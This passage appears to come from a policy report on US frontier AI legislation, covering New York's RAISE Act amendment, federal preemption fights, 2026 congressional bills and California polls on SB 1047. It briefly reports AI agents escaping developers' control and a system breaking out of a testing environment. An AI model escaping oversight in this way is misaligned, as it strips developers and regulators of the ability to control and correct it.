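Another vote that day helps show how Republican senators voted on the RAISE Act. The Senate approved a state loan to the city of Dunkirk by 38–21, and the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025) lists the 21 no votes, all from Republicans. Fifty-nine senators also voted on the RAISE Act. If they were the same senators, at least 20 of the 21 Republicans supported the act, and the gap between the parties was at most five points. The gap was 86 points in the California Senate's final vote on SB 1047 and 64 points in the California Assembly's vote on SB 53, a weaker bill.

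Republican senators George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo also cosponsored the bill, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* lists three Republican Assembly members among the sponsors. All four of SB 1047's authors were Democrats. Borrello led the opposition to the Dunkirk loan, another bill Gounardes sponsored, and compared it to a payday loan, so he was not simply being agreeable to Gounardes when he cosponsored the RAISE Act.

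The party hypothesis fails here, at least for the Senate. But Republican support may have been less firm than the vote's margin suggests. SB 1047 also passed its first California Senate vote easily, before most Republicans there turned against it. New York's senators voted less than three months after Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act and three days after its last amendment. The Senate Rules Committee approved it 20–0 on the day of the floor vote. The industry then had six months to lobby Hochul, but the Republicans never had to vote on the original bill again.

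### The negotiation with Hochul

A California governor must sign or veto a bill as the legislature passed it. New York's governor can also use a chapter amendment, signing a bill on legislators' promise to pass a second one that changes it. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, a sponsor can also ask the legislature to delay sending a passed bill to the governor, which leaves time to bargain. The legislature did not send the RAISE Act to Hochul until 9 December.

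By then Newsom had signed SB 53. Bores and Gounardes welcomed it in September and said that "like California's new law", their own bill did "a simple, crucial thing" (New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025)). They meant to encourage Hochul to sign, but the comparison also made SB 53 an obvious alternative for her to offer them.

Hochul first proposed a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, but the sponsors refused to weaken their bill that much. After a stalemate, legislative leaders won several additions to the California text.

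Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that the argument for uniform rules across states helped technology lobbyists win the changes that moved the bill toward SB 53. An American Prospect article, reposted by Celerity (2025) as *New York Governor Kathy Hochul Caves to Big Tech on AI Safety*, said that technology interests that had held fundraisers favored Hochul's language. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. They gave no breakdown, so the figure is hard to check or compare with spending in California.

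Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. The Senate passed the chapter amendment on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and she signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Legislators could have refused to pass the amendment and kept the stronger law she had already signed. But she would then have had little reason to trust them in later negotiations, and might have vetoed bills she would otherwise have amended.

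### What the amendment removed, kept and added

The chapter amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed the June text and put a new one in its place.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the amendment | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
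| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban | Same |
| Safety plan | Protections and testing procedures | How the company "handles" ten subjects, "in detail" | Slightly stricter |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Stricter |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Stricter for repeat violations |
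| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office that can make rules | Stricter |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | One year later |

The revenue test excludes companies that spend heavily before they earn much. If the company in the earlier examples were a startup with $50 million in revenue, the June bill would have applied to it in full. Under the amended law, it would have only the lighter duties that SB 53 gives small developers and would not face the attorney general's penalties. City & State noted that the June bill would also have covered developers in countries such as China, where developers often have lower revenue.

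The sponsors counted the 72-hour deadline as a major success, but the amendment made it apply to far fewer incidents. Under the June bill, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. The amended law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Like SB 53, the law still requires companies to report some deception by models, even if nobody is hurt.

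The amendment also removed the state's right to see nearly complete safety plans on request and the bill's provision for injunctions. In return, it requires large developers to give the new office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Developers must also register, name their main owners and pay fees that cover the office's costs. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for companies of this size.

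The office's power to make rules may turn out to be the most important addition. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements without a new law, so it could obtain some of the information that the June bill would have given the state. It cannot use that power to restore the ban on releasing dangerous models, because the ban is not a reporting requirement.

Hochul explained her changes in her signing memorandum, writing that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a fair criticism of parts of the bill. The June text did not define an "unreasonable" risk, and the new list of ten subjects specifies more precisely what a company's plan must cover.

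But her explanation does not account for several of the changes. The test based on computing costs was about as specific as the one based on revenue, and a $10 million penalty is no vaguer than a $1 million one. Although the ban was vague, she could have asked for a clearer standard instead of dropping it.

The memorandum also addressed developers' worry about being held responsible for models that other people have changed. In such cases, an incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This allowance matters most for open-weight models.

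### How the two sides described the result

The sponsors called the law a victory. Bores told City & State that they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country. The RAISE Act is stronger than SB 53 on reporting deadlines and oversight, but it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, also celebrated a win over "Big Tech".

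The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, judged that the law went no further in substance than SB 53. They thought the industry had managed to limit reports and enforcement to more serious incidents, though it had failed to get a 15-day deadline. Their view fits the text better than the sponsors' does. The amended law penalizes companies for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own plans. It does not make developers liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable, although an early report, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), said it would.

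OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law once Hochul and the legislature had agreed on it, but other parts of the industry stayed hostile. Technology lobbying groups had resisted the bill and promised more pressure on legislators who regulate AI, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress. Developers and investors had split similarly over SB 53.

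### Preparations in 2026

New York spent 2026 building the new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), within the Department of Financial Services. In September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

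The legislature passed several other AI bills in 2026, but none as prominent as the RAISE Act, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). Legislators did not restore the ban or the larger penalties. Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", a few days after Newsom asked experts to consider one.

The public will learn little from the law at first, because incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law and the office's first annual report is not due until 2028. The office may share reports with other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed sending them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

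### Why both governors accepted less than legislators had passed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a weaker law, while Hochul got a similar law by amending the RAISE Act. Much of this difference comes from the two states' procedures.

New York's procedure may also explain the size of the Senate majority. A senator who expects the governor to revise a bill can vote for it without worrying much about its details. Hochul often revised bills in this way, including bills unrelated to technology. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025) reported that she signed a prison oversight bill that same month after cutting back its plan to double the size of a state commission. In California, where no such revision was possible, seven Assembly Democrats voted against SB 1047.

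However, the bill's sponsors do not seem to have asked for extra provisions that they expected to lose. They had removed the audit requirement themselves in June, and they held out against Hochul's first offer until the talks stalled. In any case, legislators' expectations can explain why they voted for a strong bill, but not why the governor wanted a weaker one.

Responsibility for the state's economy explains Newsom's actions better than Hochul's. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so New York had fewer to protect. A company could not escape the RAISE Act by leaving New York, because the law covers any frontier model deployed there. Hochul wanted to attract AI work, and in November 2026 she launched a $55 million AI research center at Binghamton. But lower penalties for a few very large developers would do little for jobs in the state.

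Industry pressure best explains the content of Hochul's changes. Lobbyists asked for uniform rules, and she offered the text of a law that the largest developers already had to follow. Both governors also ended up with rules that required disclosure but did not make developers answer to the state for releasing a dangerous model, the duty developers had fought hardest.

The evidence for pressure is still circumstantial. A governor could favor uniform rules without any lobbying, since they save companies money without necessarily making anyone less safe. Hochul also adopted SB 53's provisions as a package, so it is risky to infer a motive from any one of them. Her wider record is mixed. She rejected a health-data privacy bill the same month, and Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) described a long practice of balancing progressive bills against those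 backed by industry. But in July 2026 she ordered a one-year moratorium on building large data centers, which hurt AI companies more directly than anything in the original RAISE Act would have.

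## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

The nine House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 argued, among other things, that Congress rather than California should regulate frontier AI. Nine months later, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The seven SB 1047 opponents still in office (Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) all voted against the bill that contained the moratorium.

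That was not necessarily inconsistent, since someone who thinks Congress should write the rules can still object to suspending state laws before Congress has written any. But they should also support federal rules once someone proposes them, and accept that those rules might override California's. Several proposals for federal rules appeared in 2026, and Peters is the only one of the seven who clearly did both.

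### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the year's main budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. The House version covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems but exempted those with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. SB 53, which California enacted that September, relies on civil penalties, so the House version would have barred the state from enforcing it.

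Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called the AI moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech" and proposed deleting it, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025), but the committee rejected his proposal.

| Vote in 2025 | Result | Democrats, aye–no | Republicans, aye–no |
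|---|---|---|---|
| House committee: delete the moratorium, May | 24–29 | 24–0 | 0–29 |
| Full House: pass the budget bill with the moratorium, 22 May | 215–214 | 0–212 | 215–2 |
| Senate: delete the moratorium, 1 July | 99–1 | 47–0 | 52–1 |

(The Senate's Democrats include two independents who sit with them.)

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) gives the committee count, and the Carbon Capture Coalition's *House EC Full Committee Reconciliation Markup of Con. Res. 14* (2025) confirms that members voted along party lines. Peters and Barragán sat on the committee, so both must have voted to delete the moratorium.

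The full House vote is much weaker evidence of anyone's views on AI, because the budget bill dealt mainly with taxes and spending. After the Senate deleted the moratorium, every House Democrat voted against the bill again.

The Senate's margin also overstates opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate effort to pass it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Even he voted to delete it once it was clear it would fail.

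California's House Democrats, led by Doris Matsui of Sacramento, wrote to Senate leaders that June to oppose the AI moratorium (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025)). Like Newsom in his veto message, they pointed to California's large share of the leading AI companies, but they used it to argue that state rules and a thriving industry could coexist. They also argued that Congress learns from the states. Over the five years before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a national law against sharing intimate images without consent, several states had made it a crime.

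In 2024, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had wanted California to wait for Congress. Matsui's group thought Congress would write better laws if states went first.

The industry was divided over the moratorium. The Chamber of Commerce supported it, according to IVN, a news site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and safety plans, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

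### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Matsui organized a second letter, and about 80 House Democrats signed it (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025)). The signers included Pelosi, Khanna and Bera, three of the 2024 opponents of SB 1047. Luz Rivas, who had voted against SB 1047 in the Assembly before winning Tony Cárdenas's House seat, was one of the first four signers.

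The signers praised SB 53 as "a common-sense framework" that protected the public without slowing innovation. They also wrote that the federal government had "yet to enact, or even seriously discuss" a comprehensive AI safety law. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier request that Newsom veto SB 1047, in which members of Congress cited "ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies" as an alternative, according to a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). Khanna and Bera joined that request and, fifteen months later, signed the statement praising SB 53.

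Lofgren, Peters, Barragán and Correa did not sign. Most House Democrats didn't either, so the missing names reveal little.

The attempt to override state AI laws through the defense bill failed, and on 11 December President Trump issued an executive order instead. Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* reports that the order told federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal money, including broadband funds.

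Lofgren called the order "not lawful" the same day, but she was still open to a national rule made by Congress. She said that if Trump wanted to deal with contradictory state laws, he could work with both parties in Congress to "debate and pass a federal standard" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025)).

At a hearing on 14 January 2026, Lofgren (2026) said that without a federal framework, states should experiment with ways to manage AI's risks, and that Congress should not override them "while we twiddle our thumbs". She added that she would not defend every state AI law, and said that Newsom had vetoed some California legislation, "with the support of the delegation", because it was not appropriate.

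She presumably meant SB 1047, though "the delegation" was an exaggeration, since only nine of the state's 40 House Democrats had publicly opposed that bill.

Lofgren had reversed her view of what states should do when Congress has not acted. In 2024, when there was also no federal framework, she and Eshoo wrote that state legislatures "should defer to the federal legislative efforts" on the subjects SB 1047 covered. Under the rule she stated in 2026, California could have legislated on those subjects.

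In Lofgren's defense, she had asked California to hold back voluntarily in 2024 and had not asked Congress to force it. The harms she cited in 2026, such as sexual images made by the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent, were already occurring, and she had supported a targeted approach to such harms in 2024. But Trump's order also threatened laws like SB 53, because it asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Lofgren made no exception for frontier models when she defended the states. Looking back on the vetoed legislation, she called it inappropriate but did not say that the subject belonged to Congress.

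The order had achieved little by June 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, the Department of Commerce had not published its list of onerous state laws, so the Federal Communications Commission could not begin its part.

### Scott Peters and the offer of a national standard

In early June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had opposed SB 1047, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it paired limits on state law with federal duties. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits, and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The Secretary of Commerce could have set minimum quality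 standards.

In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to a Roll Call article on ArcaMax. Laws on the use of AI would have stayed in force. For example, a state could still have required employers to disclose that they used AI to screen job applicants, but probably could not have told a developer how to plan for catastrophic risks. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. After three years, the states would have regained the power to regulate AI development unless Congress extended the override.

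Other House Democrats objected at once. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, three co-chairs of the AI commission the party had set up in December 2025, said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Lofgren was an ex officio co-chair, according to the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), but the statement came only from the other three, so it is not evidence of her view.

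Lieu had said that same December that he could accept federal override if it came with a reasonable national standard, but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought its override of state laws was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

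Trahan and Obernolte then narrowed the override. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set duties according to a developer's size and create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risks. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases. But transparency, auditing and reporting were also the main subjects of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so even the narrower override threatened the two state laws that safety advocates most wanted to keep.

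Peters cosponsored the FRONTIER Act and had supported the June draft. He wanted "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). He had voted in committee against the ten-year moratorium, so he supported overriding state laws only if federal rules replaced them. His record is the best evidence that any of the 2024 signers really objected to SB 1047 because it was a state bill.

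Even so, the duties Peters accepted were lighter than those in SB 1047, and he may have preferred the federal bill partly for that reason. Like SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act required audits, but its sponsors did not describe any ban on releasing dangerous models or any right for the government to seek damages. The danger had also become harder to dismiss. Another cosponsor, Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

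By supporting the June draft, which contained whistleblower protections, Peters also met a request that Americans for Responsible Innovation had made of the 2024 opponents after the veto 20 months earlier. MacKenzie relates that the group's president, Brad Carson, had pressed them above all on whistleblowers, arguing that nondisclosure agreements kept employees from warning federal officials about risks.

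The others did less publicly. Pelosi, Khanna and Bera offered in their November 2025 letter to work on "robust federal legislation", but none of them led any of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026. Lofgren supported ten AI bills, listed by her office, that the Science Committee passed on 25 June 2026. One dealt with reporting flaws in AI systems, but most of the titles concerned research, education, data and the workforce. She had cited that kind of federal work in 2024 as a reason for California to wait.

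### The Democratic bills of late 2026

Over the summer, AI agents got out of their developers' control in several incidents, and pressure on Congress grew. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a plan by Senate negotiators that would have given developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

Two days later, safety and consumer groups wrote to the Senate with their minimum terms. They wanted the government, not companies, to set standards, and they wanted mandatory independent audits. They also wanted federal law to be a "strong floor", meaning that states could add stricter rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). For example, if a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which a uniform national standard would override.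 The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, two of SB 1047's three sponsors.

By December the main Democratic bills met the demand on state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

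| Proposal | What it would require of developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nothing | No enforcement for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Override of laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, tiered by size of developer | One national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk |
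| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Government approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Testing by government staff inside companies, binding standards, liability | Stronger state laws survive |

In July Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", but within a few months she had revised her bill so that it no longer guaranteed one. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. Perhaps Democrats had accepted an override of state laws to win Republican support and could drop it once they were about to take control of Congress. But at least one Republican did not insist on an override. Celeste Maloy of Utah backed the SAFE AI Act, which does not include one.

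Schiff's MONITOR Act shows how far some Democrats had moved since 2024. Under SB 1047, developers would have decided for themselves whether a model was too dangerous to release, and the state could have sued if they judged badly. The MONITOR Act would require them to get approval before releasing a model. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had heard about AI's "existential threat to humankind for years". He was one of the 31 California Democrats in the House who took no part in the public campaign against SB 1047.

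So was Sara Jacobs of San Diego, who wrote the SAFE AI Act with Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Their draft would also let the regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI development. The regulator could in effect stop a company from fully automating its research. Hashim and colleagues considered the draft the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

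These bills rely on testing even more heavily than SB 1047 did. Lofgren's main objection in 2024 was that the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties, and that objection also applies to federal laws. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but a year later it disagreed with safety advocates over federal law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would also have overridden some state laws, and it would not have required the companies' evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates called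 it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, which addressed only one of the complaints.

The draft was only partly a reversal for Anthropic, which had long preferred federal rules and in July 2024 had asked California for similar limits on enforcement before any harm occurred. The provision on evaluators is harder to explain, because a month before the leak Newsom had signed a law, endorsed by Anthropic, under which California would decide which outside bodies were qualified to assess AI systems.

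The leaked draft fits the industry hypothesis better than Anthropic's earlier conduct did, because this time Anthropic and the advocates wanted different things. They had agreed on SB 53, a disclosure law that required little of Anthropic beyond what it was already doing. A federal power to block the release of its models would burden the company much more.

### A principle or an argument for the occasion

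The nine opponents of SB 1047 ended up in different places on federal authority.

| Member | Later record | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Peters | Opposed the moratorium, then backed federal duties that would override state laws | Held to the argument |
| Zoe Lofgren | Wanted a federal standard, and freedom for states until Congress passed one | Changed what states should do in the meantime |
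| Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna, Ami Bera | Opposed an override without federal protections, and praised SB 53 | Defended a state law on the same subject |
| Nanette Barragán | Voted in committee to delete the moratorium | Opposed a ban without rules; view of a federal standard unclear |
| Lou Correa | Voted against the House budget bill | Too little evidence |
| Anna Eshoo, Tony Cárdenas | Left Congress in January 2025 | Not tested |

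At best, most of them had a preference for federal authority that depended on what the state law required and who controlled Washington. Lofgren and Eshoo had said that AI was a federal matter because of competition with China and the need for international agreements. Both reasons apply equally to SB 1047 and SB 53, yet Pelosi, Khanna and Bera praised SB 53, which suggests that they had objected more to SB 1047's demands on developers than to California's involvement.

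Partisanship may also explain the change. In 2024 a Democratic administration was writing guidance on AI, and Democrats could reasonably have expected Washington to do more. By 2025 Republicans were trying to override state laws and had nothing to replace them with. The committee vote on the moratorium split exactly along party lines, and the Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 could defend California without breaking with their party.

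Industry ties predict Democrats' positions on the moratorium on state AI laws less well than their positions on SB 1047. Khanna and Lofgren had some of the best-documented links to AI companies, yet both defended the states' right to regulate, which the Chamber of Commerce wanted to suspend. Their position is easier to reconcile with industry influence if they were responding to particular companies, because companies also disagreed about the moratorium.

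Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Peters and others who wanted a single national standard will then have to decide whether to support bills from their own party that let California and New York go further.

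## Voters: polls on the bill and the 2026 House races of two state sponsors

Five statewide polls in 2024 found that most California voters supported SB 1047. A sixth, commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, found more opponents than supporters. In every poll with a party breakdown, Republican voters supported the bill much more than Republican legislators did.

In 2026 Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the California and New York bills, ran for the US House against other Democrats. Wiener won and Bores lost, and people in the AI industry spent millions of dollars both for and against Bores.

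### Six polls on SB 1047

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, paid for a poll in May 2024, according to The American Prospect. The pollsters told likely voters that companies would have to test their most powerful AI systems, add "reasonable safeguards" against disasters and answer to the attorney general if they didn't. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports that 77 percent supported this, 55 percent strongly. The question contained no argument against the proposal.

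The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants government action against catastrophic risks from AI, ran three polls that summer and presented arguments from both sides. Support for the bill was 59 percent in July (AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024)) and 65 percent in early August (AIPI's *Poll*). The American Prospect reported that it reached 70 percent in late August.

The firm Bold Decision polled likely voters for the Chamber less than a week after AIPI's early August poll. Of those surveyed, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*).

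Because critics had complained about earlier polls that showed wide support for the bill, AIPI wrote its September poll questions with Dean Ball, the policy writer who opposed it. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against.

| Pollster and date (2024) | Sample | Support–oppose (%) | Support among Democrats / independents / Republicans (%) |
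|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | 77–not given | 82 / 73 / 73 |
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 voters | 59–20 | 71 / 51 / 44 |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | 65–25 | 72 / 62 / 57 |
| Bold Decision for the Chamber, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | 28–46 | Not given |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 62–25 | 68 / 58 / 53 |

The margins of error ranged from about three to five points for the full samples and were larger for each party. Some of the changes between AIPI's polls, such as the rise from 44 to 57 percent among Republicans, may therefore be due to chance. The 37-point difference between AIPI's early August poll and the Chamber's is far too large to be explained that way.

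A seventh poll, by YouGov, surveyed registered voters nationwide. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80 percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill. Another of the bill's sponsors commissioned the poll, and most respondents did not live in California, so it is weak evidence about the pressure on Newsom or the legislature.

### How the wording changed the answers

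AIPI's July question and the Chamber's August question both came before Wiener's largest amendments, so they described much the same bill.

| | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests, and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions | Create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI models |
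| Whom it would affect | Companies that develop advanced AI | "Small startup companies", which might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines |
| Arguments in favor | Future models might help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |
| Arguments against | Red tape, harm to innovation and to small and open-source developers, companies leaving the state | Companies leaving, and taking investment and jobs with them |
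| Support–oppose | 59–20 | 28–46 |

The Chamber's question was misleading about startups, because fines of that size were possible only for companies whose training or fine-tuning exceeded the bill's thresholds. Just before asking it, the pollsters told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years.

Wiener called it the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. A push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey. A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. That may explain why the question mentioned fines, but the bill did not single out small startups.

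AIPI's question had a milder slant. Few people will object to liability for a company that failed to take "appropriate precautions", and one of the arguments AIPI attributed to opponents was that supporters were "fear mongering". The question left out Zoe Lofgren's main objection, that nobody yet knew how to test models reliably.

The September poll is the best check on this slant. Ball and AIPI told respondents that the bill might harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, a stronger objection than most in the July question. Support was still 62 percent, about the same as in AIPI's own polls.

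Support depended heavily on which arguments voters heard. It was 77 percent when they heard no objections, between 59 and 70 percent when they heard both sides, and 28 percent when they heard only objections. Most people probably had no settled opinion of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them. But even the Chamber's question did not produce a majority against the bill, because 26 percent of respondents were neutral.

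The polls are least useful on the bill's details. In early August, AIPI asked about changes that Anthropic had requested. Just 17 percent agreed that companies should be liable only after a catastrophe, while 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before one happened. This suggests that voters wanted prevention, but a poll can't show whether Anthropic was right that nobody yet knew which precautions to enforce.

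Wording also mattered when pollsters asked who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent preferred the federal government and 25 percent the state. In the September poll, 47 percent thought California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 percent thought only the federal government should act. Voters may well have agreed both with Lofgren that Congress was the better place for AI rules and with Wiener that California should not wait for Congress.

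### Voters were less divided by party than legislators

The gap between the parties in support for the bill was much smaller among voters than in the Assembly. The table counts voters who were unsure and Assembly members who did not vote as not supporting the bill.

| | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, May | 82% | 73% | 9 points |
| Voters, July | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
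| Voters, early August | 72% | 57% | 15 points |
| Voters, September | 68% | 53% | 15 points |
| Assembly members, 28 August | 74% | 12% | 62 points |

Democratic legislators supported the bill at about the same rate as Democratic voters, so nearly all of the gap between legislators and voters came from Republicans. Republican voters backed the bill by 44 to 33 percent even in July, when their poll result was least favorable.

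Republican legislators risked little by ignoring those voters. In the July poll, 30 percent of Republicans said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who had supported the bill, 25 percent said less likely, and 45 percent said it made no difference. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and party colleagues, whereas AIPI gave the people it surveyed only a short description of the bill.

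One question in the September poll named prominent people and groups on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, a large union and most of the legislature, and the opponents included two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. The parties had differed by 15 points on the bill itself, but on this question 50 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans sided with the supporters. This is strong evidence against the party hypothesis as it applies to voters.

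In the July poll, 64 percent of respondents who worked in the technology industry supported SB 1047 and 17 percent opposed it, according to AIPI's *New Poll*. They were slightly more favorable than voters in general, although most of the industry's trade associations opposed the bill. There were probably few of these respondents, and many may have had jobs unrelated to AI, but there is no sign that technology workers as a whole shared their industry's official position.

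### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Later surveys asked about AI rules in general or about newer laws, so they cannot show whether support for SB 1047 changed. In a 2025 survey of 1,601 California adults, the Carnegie Endowment found that majorities put safety ahead of innovation and thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put safety first.

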